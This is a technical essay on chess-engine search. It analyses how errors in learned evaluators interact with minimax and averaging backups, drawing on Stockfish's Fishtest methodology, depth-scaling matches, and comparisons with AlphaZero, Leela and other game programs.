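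Another explanation, usually credited to Pearl, is that real games contain early decisive errors. Many legal chess moves lose a queen or allow checkmate within a few plies. The search can evaluate these outcomes with near certainty, so it has reliable leaves that the simple models lack, and deeper search finds more of them.

Real-valued scores also help. In a model with only wins and losses, every error is as large as it can be. A chess evaluator's errors are mostly small, and a small error can change the choice of move only when two moves are close in value, so the wrong choice does little harm. This can reverse the pathology, as in the example with four equal leaves, where two plies of minimax reduced the typical error from s to about 0.67s. If the leaves had been far apart in value, the search would have copied the score of the decisive leaf, with a typical error of s, the same as from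 evaluating a single position.

The evaluator may also become more accurate deeper in the tree. This is true in tactical lines such as the bishop sacrifice on h7, but it is doubtful as a general explanation. In Beal's original model with 40 moves per position, the evaluator would have to make 65% fewer errors with each extra ply to keep the root's error rate from growing, and one more quiet move seldom makes a position that much easier to score.

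Clustering has the best evidence, because Beal measured it in a real ending and adding it to the model can reverse the result with no other change. The explanations are compatible, though, and the effects they describe probably all help in chess. Played games show clearly that deeper search helps, at least for engines like Stockfish.

Stockfish's futility pruning also goes against Lim and Lee's advice to prune more near the root and less near the leaves. They advise this because the number of pruning errors otherwise grows too fast with depth. Futility pruning requires a smaller lead closer to the leaves, so it prunes more there. But Lim and Lee's conclusion depends on how often each pruning decision is wrong, and an engine that prunes only when a side is clearly ahead may make few enough mistakes for the opposite approach to work.

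### Errors that many leaves share

Beal's later model assumes that related positions have related values but independent errors. This is the best case for minimax, but it is unrealistic for a neural network. A network that overrates one position will probably overrate neighbouring positions too, because they share most of their inputs.

In the example with two refutations of each bad move, the risk depends heavily on how often the two errors occur together:

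| If the network overrates one refutation, chance that it overrates the other | Chance that some bad move looks good |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 100% | 26% |

In the last row, the second refutation gives no protection, and adding more refutations would not help. The theorem on leaf-disjoint strategies still gives the number of leaves that must be wrong, but a single flaw in the network can now make all of them wrong together.

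Shared errors weaken averaging too. Suppose that in the case of four equal leaves, half of the variance of each error comes from a part that all four have in common:

| Score at the root | Average error | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of the four | +0.73s | 0.86s |
| Minimax | −0.07s | 0.85s |
| Average of the four | 0 | 0.79s |

When the errors were independent, the average had a smaller spread than minimax, 0.50s against 0.66s. Most of that advantage disappears when the leaves share part of their error. Adding leaves would not restore it, because the shared part alone has a spread of 0.71s and averaging cannot reduce it.

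The effect of an error also depends on which leaves share it. An error common to the whole tree does no harm, because the moves keep their order. An error is harmful when it affects most positions after one move and few after the others. For example, White may be able to sacrifice a piece for an attack that the network overrates. The attack persists in nearly all the positions after the sacrifice, whatever Black replies, but is absent after a quiet move. Both minimax and averaging will then overrate the sacrifice until the search reaches positions where the attack has failed. A fortress can cause the same trouble for longer, because the extra material may stay on the board for the rest of the game.

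Correction history makes Stockfish stronger, which is some evidence that related positions share errors in its network too. The method could not help if the errors in positions with the same pawns or pieces were unrelated.

An experiment with Go programs shows that an averaging search can fail when the positions it examines share an error. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* describes a method for finding positions in which one or two extra stones, which should make no difference, change the program's move. The target was KataGo, a strong open-source program that uses a search like AlphaZero's. By adding two stones to positions from the self-play games of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, the method could make KataGo play a losing move in 58% of the games. KataGo had only 50 visits per move, far fewer than in serious play, so a larger search might well have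 avoided many of these mistakes. But the added stones usually remain on the board in the positions the search examines next, and if they cause evaluation errors in most of those positions, the average will also be wrong.

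## Testing by played games, and what deeper search does to strength

The harm from a network's errors depends on how many leaves share them, and nobody knows that number for Stockfish's network. The developers can work without it because they judge each change by whether the engine wins more games. They have also played thousands of games between copies of Stockfish that search to different depths or for different lengths of time. If deeper search made the engine choose worse moves because of the network's errors more often than it helped, the deeper copy would lose.

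### Fishtest

According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish's developers test proposed changes on Fishtest, a system that Gary Linscott wrote and that runs on volunteers' computers. By the release of Stockfish 16 in 2023, the developers could use tens of thousands of processor cores. Each volunteer's machine downloads and compiles the current and proposed versions, plays a batch of games between them and uploads the results. A server chooses which tests to run and when to stop them. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the server also checks for machines whose results differ suspiciously from the rest.

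A proposed change normally has to pass two tests. In the first, each side has 10 seconds for the whole game plus 0.1 seconds a move. In the second, it has 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes the same procedure for a new network, which the developer uploads and makes the default in a test version of the engine. Developers who expect a change to help mainly in long games can ask for a test with three minutes a side, or with eight processor threads.

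The games start from a collection of openings called a book. To avoid too many draws, the developers use openings that give one side a clear advantage. Each version plays each opening once from each side, and Fishtest scores the two games as a pair. If White wins both, the opening probably decided them, and each version gets one point.

### When a test stops

Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses about the new version's lead and stops once the results favour one strongly enough, so the number of games is not fixed in advance. Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the hypotheses as leads of 0 and 2 points in fast games, and 0.5 and 2.5 in slower games. For changes that only simplify the code, they are −1.75 and 0.25, because the developers only want to know that the change does not noticeably weaken the engine.

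These points are normalized Elo, which measures the lead against the random variation in the results:

```
e = 347.4 × (average score − 0.5) / σ
```

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single game's score, estimated from the pairs. The constant makes normalized and ordinary Elo agree for small leads when there are no draws and no pairing. On this scale, the expected length of a test does not depend on the draw rate or the book.

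As results come in, the server updates the log-likelihood ratio, or LLR. This is the logarithm of how many times more probable the results are under the higher hypothesis than under the lower one. After N games it is approximately:

```
LLR = N × (e₁ − e₀) × (e − (e₀ + e₁)/2) / 347.4²
```

The change passes if the LLR reaches 2.94, the natural logarithm of 19, and fails if it falls to −2.94. With these limits, a change whose strength exactly matches the lower hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing, and one that exactly matches the higher hypothesis has a 95% chance.

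By the same approximation, a change with no effect would pass the slower test about 1.2% of the time, and both tests about once in 1,700 attempts. A change worth 2 points at both speeds would pass both about 77% of the time. This reliability requires many games, about 260,000 per test on average for a change halfway between the two hypotheses.

### One accepted network

On 4 May 2026, the developers adopted a network that came out of a new version of the trainer. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0642* (2026) records the results of its pairs:

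| New version's points in the pair | Fast games | Slower games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 124 | 119 |
| ½ | 3,717 | 16,353 |
| 1 | 8,024 | 41,326 |
| 1½ | 3,987 | 16,906 |
| 2 | 148 | 119 |

In the fast test, the new version won 8,549 games, lost 8,231 and drew 15,220. Its average score was 0.50497, a lead of about 3.5 ordinary Elo. The pairs give a σ of 0.262, so e is 6.59:

```
LLR = 32,000 × 2 × (6.59 − 1) / 120,700 = 2.96
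```

Without pairing, the server would have needed nearly twice as many games to measure the lead equally well, because treating the 32,000 games as unrelated would have raised the variance (σ²) from 0.069 to 0.131.

The slower test was closer. The new version won 38,739 games, lost 38,186 and drew 72,721, a lead of 1.3 ordinary Elo or 2.69 normalized. The normalized figure is not far above 1.5, the midpoint between the two hypotheses, so the test took 149,646 games to reach an LLR of 2.94. The network passed both tests, with 871 more wins than losses in 181,646 games overall.

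The measured leads are probably a little too high, because keeping only the changes that score well is again subject to the optimizer's curse. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* warns that Elo estimates for successful changes are biased for this reason, and that the total gain in a later test is usually smaller than the sum of the separate gains. The second test reduces this bias because it uses new games, so luck in the first does not carry over. The developers also discourage more than four or five attempts at the same idea. The changes that pass still tend to suit the opening book used for testing, and may do less well with another.

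### What the games select for

A network that fits its training labels well can still fail on Fishtest, where the search determines which positions the network scores. At a million positions a second, the new version in the slower test above would have searched about nine trillion positions across all its games, counting only the basic 60 seconds per game. If the network had common errors that the search could find, they would have hurt its play in some of those games.

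The tests are sensitive enough for fairly uncommon errors to matter. Suppose the search runs into a flaw in a network once in 500 games, and each time the flaw turns a draw into a loss. This lowers the average score by 0.001, or about 0.7 Elo, which is 1.45 normalized points with the σ of the slower test above. If the network would otherwise have been 2 normalized points better than the old one, its chance of passing that test falls from 81% to about 6%.

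A flaw that loses half a point once in 50,000 games would lower the rating by less than 0.01 Elo, which Fishtest could never detect. Rare errors can therefore remain for years, even though the developers reject networks that the search exploits often.

The test also does not look specifically for exploitation. A network may fail because it is slow, is less accurate on average or makes a few terrible errors, and the score does not distinguish between these causes. The August 2026 network that was better but slower lost its fast test by only 679 games out of 376,800. The developers also sometimes overrule the results, as they did when they dropped the small network.

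The developers adapt the search to the network by the same process. After adding threat inputs in November 2025, they retuned the search to use more aggressive futility pruning, larger corrections to the network's scores and more extensions. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656* (2025) reports that this made no difference in fast games but gained about 2.6 Elo in 43,272 slower ones. The developers could apparently let the engine rely on the new network a little more, and they did so because it won games, without needing a theory of which scores were safe to trust.

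### An opponent with the same blind spots

The opponent in these tests is nearly the same engine, often with almost the same network. If both networks overrate the same kind of fortress, both versions will misplay it about equally often, and the errors cancel in the score. Fishtest can detect a flaw that only one version has, if it comes up often enough. But neither version has information about the other's weaknesses, so neither deliberately steers the game towards them.

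Testing against a varied group of engines would reduce this problem but create another. Grant, in *SPRT when not used for self testing*, describes an engine that starts 50 Elo below such a group. Suppose a change gains 30 Elo and passes a test that required a gain of only 5. If the developer then raises the requirement by only 5, a later change could lose strength and still pass. Testing each new version against the current one avoids this because the difference between them starts at zero every time.

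Other people test Stockfish against different engines. Rebel's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports that Stockfish 18 scored 50.7% in 3,000 games against Leela. The developers do not use such matches to decide whether to accept a network.

### One more ply

The experiment most relevant to whether the search exploits its own evaluator is a series of matches in which Stockfish played itself, with one side searching one ply deeper. Stockfish's developers do not name the version, but they added the results to their documentation after the release of Stockfish 17, so it was probably that version or a later one. The error margins correspond to 2,000 games for each one-ply increase.

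A hobbyist had run a similar series with Stockfish 9, which had a handcrafted evaluator. The table compares the newer results with those from rebel13.nl's *Experiments*.

| Depths compared | Gain with a network (Elo) | Gain for Stockfish 9 (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 170 ± 14 | 23 |
| 4 and 3 | 146 ± 14 | 105 |
| 6 and 5 | 153 ± 13 | 191 |
| 8 and 7 | 191 ± 13 | 200 |
| 9 and 8 | 186 ± 12 | 254 |
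| 10 and 9 | 162 ± 10 | 190 |
| 12 and 11 | 89 ± 9 | 136 |
| 14 and 13 | 76 ± 8 | 93 |
| 16 and 15 | 54 ± 7 | 83 |
| 18 and 17 | 52 ± 8 | 84 |

With the network, the deeper side won every match from depth 2 to depth 18, including those the table leaves out. The smallest gain was 52 Elo, several times its margin of error. The 17 gains add up to about 1,950 Elo, although such a sum is only rough.

Both sides in each match used the same network. The deeper side used it to evaluate more leaves, so it had more chances to find a position that the network overrated. If those errors had outweighed the benefit of looking further ahead, the deeper side would have lost. Beal's first model, in which errors multiply with every ply, predicts that result, but it did not occur in this range.

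The gain from each extra ply shrinks after depth 8. Slowly growing self-exploitation could produce this decline, but a learned evaluator isn't needed to explain it, because the gains also shrank for Stockfish 9, which had none, after peaking at almost the same depth. Draws explain only part of the decline, since the normalized gain, which allows for them, also fell from 289 points at depth 9 to 105 at depth 18. The main reason is probably that an extra ply changes the chosen move less often when the search is already deep.

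The sizes of the gains in the two columns are not directly comparable. To reach a nominal depth of 18 from the starting position, Stockfish 9 searched about two million nodes, while Stockfish 18 searches fewer than 200,000, so the same increase in depth adds a different amount of searching.

Fixed depth is an awkward measure even within one version. Kominek, in *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core*, found that Stockfish 17.1 at depth 10 was as strong as the same version with 8,192 nodes a move, but at depth 12 it was 34 Elo weaker than with 32,768 nodes. He also noticed that a fixed-depth search sometimes gets stuck in a position and uses an enormous number of nodes, so some of the deeper side's advantage may come from a few very long searches.

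Depth 18 is shallow for Stockfish. At the speed the developers measured in 2023, 200,000 nodes take less than a sixth of a second, so the series is weak evidence about the searches of several minutes that engines run in tournaments. Stockfish 9 was tested at greater depths and gained 13 to 56 Elo for each ply from 19 to 28, but it had no network. The last Stockfish 9 match, between depths 31 and 30, ended level after only 100 games.

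### More time

Matches with unequal thinking time test the effect of longer searches. In one set, Stockfish's developers measured how much a 20% difference in time changed the strength of each version from Stockfish 5 to Stockfish 17.1. The effect was between 28 and 39 Elo in every version, including 34 in Stockfish 11 (the last release without a network), 30 in Stockfish 12 and 29 in Stockfish 17.1. These three figures are hard to tell apart because the error margins are 4 to 9 Elo. Extra time evidently did not lose its value when Stockfish adopted the learned evaluator.

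In an older tournament of very fast games, the same handicap lowered Stockfish 11's rating by about 40 Elo and Stockfish 15's by only about 25, which suggested that the handicap's effect was declining. Stockfish 15 was far stronger than most of its opponents there, which may be why it lost less. The side with more time came out ahead in both sets of results.

The developers also gave Stockfish 14 more and more time against Stockfish 17. The table shows Stockfish 17's lead in Elo, and each result comes from 71,680 games.

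| Stockfish 14's time | Stockfish 17 has 10 s + 0.1 s a move | Stockfish 17 has 60 s + 0.6 s a move |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 165 | 164 |
| 4 times as much | 42 | 88 |
| 6 times as much | 7 | 63 |
| 8 times as much | −18 | 46 |

In fast games, Stockfish 14 needed a little over six times as much time as Stockfish 17 to match it. In slower games, the developers estimated that it would need 16 times as much. They extrapolated that figure from tests that went up to eight times, where Stockfish 17 was still 46 Elo ahead. The estimate is reasonable, since going from four to eight times cut the lead by 42 Elo, and another cut of that size would nearly erase it.

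The factor may have risen from 6 to 16 because Stockfish 17 makes better use of long searches than Stockfish 14, or because extra time is worth less to either engine in slower games. On the ordinary Elo scale, only the second seems to have happened. Stockfish 17's lead with equal time was the same at both speeds, while four times as much time was worth 123 Elo to Stockfish 14 in fast games and 76 in slower ones. But that scale understates leads in slower games because of draws. Both effects appear on a scale based on the pairs each side wins and loses, where Stockfish 17's lead rose from 185 to 221 points and the value of the extra time fell from 145 to 123.

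Stockfish 14's own gains are the most useful figures for judging whether its search exploits its evaluator. With eight times as much time, it gained 183 Elo in fast games and 118 in slower ones, and it was still improving when it had eight minutes for the game plus 4.8 seconds a move. These results extend the evidence well beyond depth 18 and to games against an opponent with a different network. But they measure only the overall effect, so an engine that lost some games by exploiting its evaluator and won many more by searching deeper would produce the same table.

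### More candidate moves

Stockfish can also show two or more of its best moves, each with its own score and line of play. To do so, it has to work out a proper score for each move, not only check whether the later moves beat the first.

Stockfish's developers measured how working out several lines affects the quality of the first choice. With the depth fixed at 18, an engine was 46 Elo stronger with two lines than with one, and 64 Elo stronger with five. But under a time limit, Stockfish 15.1 lost 97 Elo with two lines and 235 with five.

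| Lines | Fixed depth of 18 (Elo) | 60 s + 0.6 s a move (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +46 | −97 |
| 3 | +54 | −157 |
| 4 | +60 | −199 |
| 5 | +64 | −235 |

At fixed depth, an engine that scored five moves carefully was fooled less often than one that concentrated on a single move, even though the optimizer's curse gets worse with more candidates. A fuller search of the second-best move seems to have found overrated moves less often than it found good moves that the usual shortcuts had missed.

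However, this is weak evidence about the curse. The single-line search already considers every root move in some form, so adding lines hardly changes the number of candidates, only how carefully the engine examines them. The engine with more lines also searches more nodes at the same depth, so some of its gain must come from that extra work. An additional ply at that depth gained about as much as the extra lines did. The losses under a time limit do not point to exploitation either, because the engine spends time on alternatives that it could have spent searching its best line more deeply.

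### From one release to the next

Stockfish 12 was the first release with a network, and its developers announced that it would typically win at least ten times as many game pairs against Stockfish 11 as it lost. Such a gain would be surprising if maximising over a learned evaluator were as harmful as the 2017 argument suggested. The developers later ran a tournament between releases using three opening books and a very fast time control of 5 seconds a side plus 0.05 seconds a move. The table gives the Elo gain from each release to the next.

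| Releases | Unbalanced openings | Three-move openings | Eight-move openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 11 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 11 to 12 | 174 | 217 | 174 |
| 12 to 13 | 71 | 78 | 65 |
| 13 to 14 | 77 | 75 | 67 |
| 14 to 15 | 74 | 50 | 42 |

The step to Stockfish 12 was more than twice as large as any other in the table. The network accounts for only part of it, because the developers also retuned the rest of the engine, and the network alone had gained about 93 Elo in tests when they first added it.

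Very fast games are the least likely to reveal a search that exploits its evaluator, because the search has little time to find the evaluator's errors. In the Computer Chess Index (2026) ratings, the gain from Stockfish 11 to Stockfish 12 falls from 168 points at the short time control to 105 at the long one and 90 at the very long one.

Rating gaps between other releases shrink by about the same proportion, so this shrinkage is only weak evidence that a deeper search does more damage with a learned evaluator. From Stockfish 9 to Stockfish 11, both with handcrafted evaluators, the gain was 75 points at the short time control and 43 at the very long one. From Stockfish 12 to Stockfish 18, both with networks, the gains were 227 and 135. More draws and smaller returns from extra time probably account for most of the shrinkage in all three cases. The ratings are also noisy. For example, Stockfish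 15.1 is rated 9 points below Stockfish 15 at the long time control.

The most recent large measurements come from Fishtest's slower games. In the official test quoted by Guier (2025) in *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*, a version from shortly before Stockfish 18 was 44.8 ± 1.3 Elo stronger than Stockfish 17 with one processor thread and 40.5 ± 1.3 Elo stronger with eight. On the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish 18 is only 10 to 31 points above Stockfish 17, depending on the time control. The conditions differ, and gains against an engine's own predecessor may not carry over in full to other opponents.

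Kominek estimates that newer versions of Stockfish need far less search to play equally well. Stockfish 1.9.1, from 2010, has to search about four million nodes a move to match Stockfish 17.1 at depth 10, which searches roughly 8,000.

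## Maximising and averaging searches compared

Stockfish plays better when it searches longer, but an averaging search might play better still with the same scores. The best-known evidence comes from Stockfish's matches against AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which both use averaging searches. These engines differ from Stockfish in many other ways, so smaller experiments that keep the evaluator and change the search provide better evidence about the backup rule.

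### AlphaZero against Stockfish 8

AlphaZero played its matches against Stockfish before Stockfish had a neural network. In the 2017 match, AlphaZero won 25 games with White and 3 with Black, and scored 64 points out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo. AlphaZero ran on four tensor processing units, Google's chips for neural networks, and Stockfish 8 ran on 64 processor threads. Both engines had one minute per move.

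According to chess24, critics objected that Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for its transposition table, ran on an unusual number of threads, and could not spend more than the fixed minute on difficult moves. The complaint about memory has some merit, because at 70 million positions a second Stockfish visited about 4.2 billion positions per move, while a table of that size holds roughly 100 million.

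DeepMind addressed most of these objections in a 1,000-game match in 2018. Each engine had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it did in TCEC. According to ChessBase, it also had a 32-gigabyte hash table and access to endgame tablebases. AlphaZero's score fell to 57.5%, a lead of about 52 Elo.

AlphaZero also won shorter matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) reports that the version with the book won a substantial number of games with White. Silver and colleagues say AlphaZero lost more games in that match because they had added some randomness to its opening moves to avoid repeated games.

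The hardware still differed. Silver and colleagues compare one of their chips to a high-end graphics card of the time, but there is no agreed way to decide how many processor cores would fairly match four of the chips.

### Stockfish against Leela

Leela's matches are more informative because both engines have had learned evaluators since August 2020. Leela had won the Chess.com final 106–94 that spring, when Stockfish's evaluator was still handcrafted. In TCEC, Stockfish has won every season from the 18th onwards, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* and its report on the following season. Leela was the losing finalist in all six seasons from 23 to 28. Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, lists its scores:

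| Season | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| 24 | 52 | 48 |
| 25 | 52 | 48 |
| 26 | 57 | 43 |
| 27 | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| 28 | 57.5 | 42.5 |

Stockfish scored 335.5 points out of 600, or 55.9%, which corresponds to a lead of about 41 Elo. This figure depends heavily on the openings. My TCEC Experience's *Season 26 superfinal statistics* (2024) explains that the organisers assign them, leaving the engines almost no choice. In the season 28 final, Stockfish won 36 games, lost 21 and drew 43, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). Many of the decisive games probably went to the side that the opening favoured. Leela lost one game because it ran out of time in a drawn position, probably through a bug, which had nothing to do with its evaluator or backup rule.

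In season 29, which ended in April 2026, Leela missed the final. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* reports that Reckless took its place. Reckless, also an alpha-beta engine with a small network, lost to Stockfish 59–41, a slightly wider margin than in any of Leela's six finals. So the gap between these two maximising engines was at least as large as the usual gap between Stockfish and the best averaging engine. Leela reportedly scored 50% against Stockfish in an earlier stage of that season, but Blass does not count this result because there were so few games.

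The two engines differ in at least six ways besides the backup rule:

| | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small, with a first layer updated after each move | Large and deep |
| Speed | Tens of millions of positions a second | Tens of thousands |
| Hardware | Processor cores | Graphics cards |
| Choice of moves to search | Hand-tuned rules and the record of earlier searches | Probabilities from the network |
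| Unpromising moves | Pruned, or searched less deeply | Given few visits |
| Training data | Largely Leela's since 2021 | Its own games |

The finals show that an engine can maximise over a learned evaluator and still beat the best averaging engine, but they cannot show that maximising helped. Stockfish searches about a thousand times as many positions, so it could be winning despite its backup rule, and no match result could rule that out. Some of Stockfish's strength also comes from an averaging search, through the training data the engines share.

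### How an average approaches the maximum

AlphaZero's average moves towards the minimax value because the search visits the best moves most often. Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers, in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, give the rule for choosing the next move to visit. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (n + 1)

Q is the move's average score so far, and P is the probability that the network gives the move. N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves with few visits.

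Suppose that a position has three moves with average scores of +0.30, +0.10 and −0.20, and that the search has visited them 900, 60 and 40 times. The position's value is then:

```
(900 × 0.30 + 60 × 0.10 + 40 × (−0.20)) / 1000 = 0.268
```

The plain average of the three scores is 0.067, and the maximum is 0.30. After 1,000 visits, the value is already much closer to the maximum.

The gap keeps shrinking as the search grows. A worse move gets another visit only when its bonus makes up for its lower score. If the scores stay the same, its visit count grows roughly with the square root of the total number of visits, so quadrupling the total only doubles the visits to worse moves.

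| Total visits | Visits to each move | Value of the position |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900, 60, 40 | 0.268 |
| 4,000 | 3,800, 120, 80 | 0.284 |
| 100,000 | 99,000, 600, 400 | 0.297 |

The same thing happens at every level of the tree, so the root value approaches the minimax value too.

The averaging search still differs from minimax because more leaves contribute to its result. If 90% of the visits followed the favoured move at every ply, only about 35% would be on the main line after ten plies (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The rest would end in side lines, and their scores would also enter the average, so independent errors could still partly cancel.

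### Changing the backup rule in one engine

In 2018 Daniel Shawul tried several backup rules in an MCTS version of his chess engine, Scorpio, using its handcrafted evaluator each time. He described the rules in a reply to fierz in *MCTS with minmax backup operator?*.

In Shawul's tournament, each version played nearly 700 games. The ratings are relative to the average of all the versions.

| Backup rule | Rating (Elo) |
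|---|---|
| Minimax | +425 |
| Three parts minimax, one part average | +321 |
| Minimax, averaged with the position's earlier values | −58 |
| Average, averaged with the position's earlier values | −194 |
| Average of the current scores only | −672 |

Shawul (2018) says that AlphaZero uses the fourth rule. That rule finished 619 points below minimax, and even a small share of averaging made the engine weaker. The scale of the scores does not explain the weaker results, because Shawul converted the scores from centipawns to winning chances before averaging.

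The result is still weak evidence about a neural network's errors, because Shawul's program, Scorpio, had no neural network. It also had no move probabilities to guide the search, so it had no good way to ignore bad moves. It scored every legal move with a quiescence search as soon as it added the move to the tree, so the averages included many clearly bad moves.

In another of Shawul's tournaments, the ordinary alpha-beta version of Scorpio finished 593 points above the MCTS version with minimax backup. Both took the best score for the side to move and used the same evaluator, so the difference came from how they explored the tree. Shawul narrowed the gap by using ordinary alpha-beta search for the last few plies of each line in a related tree search. When alpha-beta covered the last 16 plies, that version finished slightly above ordinary Scorpio, although he attributed this mostly to luck.

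Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, got the opposite result. Prompted by Shawul's figures, he replaced averaging with minimax in his own AlphaZero-style shogi engine. He reported in the same thread that this made the engine about 150 Elo weaker at 40 visits per move, which means the minimax version would score about 30% against the averaging one.

Coulom's test is much closer to the setting of AlphaZero's argument, because his engine had a neural network and move probabilities. It is good evidence that averaging can be better in a very short search. But with only 40 visits, most positions in the tree have hardly any visits below them, and Leela makes about a thousand times as many every second. The advantage could shrink or disappear in longer searches, where the average is closer to the maximum.

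Coulom's explanation also differs from the AlphaZero paper's because it doesn't depend on errors cancelling. He thinks averaging helps the search decide where to look next. A search that overrates a move visits it more and usually discovers the mistake, but it may never return to a good move it has underrated. An average includes a player's weaker options, so it makes a position look slightly worse for the player to move and slightly better for the opponent, who could choose to enter it. Moves therefore tend to look a little better than they are, and the search is less likely to abandon a good one.

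Shawul suggested that averaging suits noisy scores and minimax suits reliable ones. Both results fit this suggestion if a short search with a new shogi network counts as the noisy case. But the two engines differed in game, evaluator, move selection and number of visits, so other explanations fit just as well.

### Minimax over learned values in other games

Cohen-Solal and Cazenave compared several searches using the same learned evaluators. Their main search, unbounded minimax, repeatedly follows the line that currently looks best for both players to its end, scores all the moves available there, and passes the best score back up. A "safe" version builds the same tree but plays the move it has selected most often, which may not have the highest score.

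The searches were tested in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and in Breakthrough and Othello, the latter on two board sizes. The opponent was MoHex 2.0, a former champion program, in Hex and Polygames, an AlphaZero-style program, in the other games. Polygames used networks that had come first or second in a 2020 tournament. The table gives the percentage of games each search won. The Hex figures are averages over three networks, and the searches had 1.5 seconds a move unless the table lists another time.

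| Search | Hex | Hex, 10 s | Breakthrough | Othello 8×8 | Othello 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe unbounded minimax | 44 | 42 | 66 | 97 | 98 |
| Unbounded minimax | 38 | 37 | 65 | 90 | 71 |
| Basic alpha-beta | 34 | 25 | 28 | 92 | 7 |
| MCTS, best exploration setting | 35 | 30 | 33 | 75 | 37 |

Both forms of unbounded minimax did better than MCTS in every column. Alpha-beta search also maximises, but its results were much more mixed. It was clearly better than MCTS in the smaller Othello, about level in the shorter Hex games and far worse in the larger Othello. As with Scorpio, the choice of positions to search mattered a great deal. This alpha-beta search tried the previous iteration's best move first but had none of Stockfish's pruning, so its poor results are weak evidence about Stockfish.

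Comparing the two forms of unbounded minimax tests the optimizer's curse more cleanly, because they differ only in how they choose the final move. Playing the most-selected move instead of the highest-scoring one won more games in every column, and in the larger Othello it raised the win rate from 71% to 98%. The highest score may come from a leaf the search has only just reached, whereas a move that has stayed on top through many visits has been checked more often. In one test with a graphics card, however, playing the highest-scoring move won 72% of Hex games and playing the most-selected move won only 61%.

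Several features of the experiment favoured minimax. The evaluators had learned from the values of a minimax search, so they may have suited minimax better. The MCTS in the table had no move probabilities, which AlphaZero and Leela rely on. In Breakthrough and Othello, the minimax searches also scored positions in batches on a graphics card. Batching had made MCTS weaker in Hex.

Polygames itself did use move probabilities, and it did better when the players had more time per move. The safe minimax search won 66% of its Breakthrough games with 1.5 seconds a move, 46% with 5 seconds and 35% with 15 seconds. In the larger Othello, its win rate fell from 98% to 79% and then 71%. This could be because the minimax search exploited its own evaluator more as it got more time, or because Polygames made better use of the extra time. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

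The exploration settings give another hint. With one of the Hex networks, MCTS won 34% of its games with no exploration bonus, when it always followed the highest average, 15% with a modest bonus, and almost none with a large one. A large bonus spreads the visits more evenly, which moves the values towards a plain average, but it also wastes time on bad moves.

Lanctot, Winands and colleagues (2014), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups*, combined the two rules. Their MCTS programs estimated a position partly from playouts, quick games that the program plays against itself from the position. Each node stored the average result of the playouts and, separately, a minimax value based on a handcrafted evaluator. The search chose moves by a mixture of the two:

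value = (1 − α) × average + α × minimax

In Breakthrough, the mixture beat the ordinary program when α was between 0.1 and 0.6, with either one or five seconds a move. With α = 0.4, it won 82.3% of games against a program that used only playouts. Some of that gain must have come from the evaluator, which the opponent did not have. In a fairer test, both programs stopped their playouts after 20 moves and applied the evaluator to the resulting position. The program that also used minimax values won 87.2% of those games. In Kalah, a game of sowing and capturing stones, values of α from 0.1 to 0.5 helped.

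With α above 0.6, the Breakthrough program behaved almost like a best-first minimax search and lost its advantage. Neither maximising nor averaging was best alone in that program. Lanctot and colleagues also cite earlier work on the board games Amazons and Lines of Action, in which MCTS programs beat minimax programs that used the same evaluator. The better choice seems to depend on the game and the rest of the search.

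Willemsen and colleagues left AlphaZero's search unchanged and varied only what the network learned from it. AlphaZero trains on the result of each self-play game, which includes the effects of random moves made for the sake of exploration. They compared this with three alternatives:

- the average value at the root of the search tree

- the average value of the most-visited move

- the network's score for the single leaf at the end of the most-visited line

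The third alternative, the score of a single leaf, is close to a minimax value. In a small artificial problem, a wrong step ended the game with either a penalty or nothing, and the only reward was at the end of a long path. The single-leaf score was the only target that taught the program to take the right step everywhere. But in Connect Four and a small version of Breakthrough, all three alternatives did better than game results and differed only marginally, so training on a single leaf's score did no visible harm. Willemsen and colleagues leave open whether their single-leaf target suffers from the winner's curse, another name for the optimizer's curse.

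### Search traps

Averaging can also make AlphaZero's search slow to reject a move that has a single strong refutation. After the search finds the refutation, the scores from the earlier, harmless lines remain in the average and make the move look better than it is.

Take the position with 900, 60 and 40 visits again, with White to move. Suppose that the search now discovers a reply to the favourite move that brings White's score down to −0.8, and that every further visit to that move reaches this reply. The favourite's average falls as follows:

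```
after 900 visits:               0.30
after 100 visits to the reply:  (270 − 80) / 1000  = 0.19
after 200 visits to the reply:  (270 − 160) / 1100 = 0.10
```

The favourite's average falls to the level of the second move only after 200 visits. AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, so the second move would then have to go from 60 visits to more than 1,100 before the search changed its choice, which would take over 1,200 visits in all. Minimax would lower the favourite's score to −0.8 as soon as it scored the reply.

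At Leela's speed, 1,200 visits take a few hundredths of a second, but the delay grows with the number of visits already made. If the search had made a million visits before it found the reply, it would need well over a million more, which would take about half a minute. Muller makes the more general point that chess scores often stay nearly constant until the search finds a new tactic, then change suddenly, and an averaging search needs thousands of visits to correct the old values.

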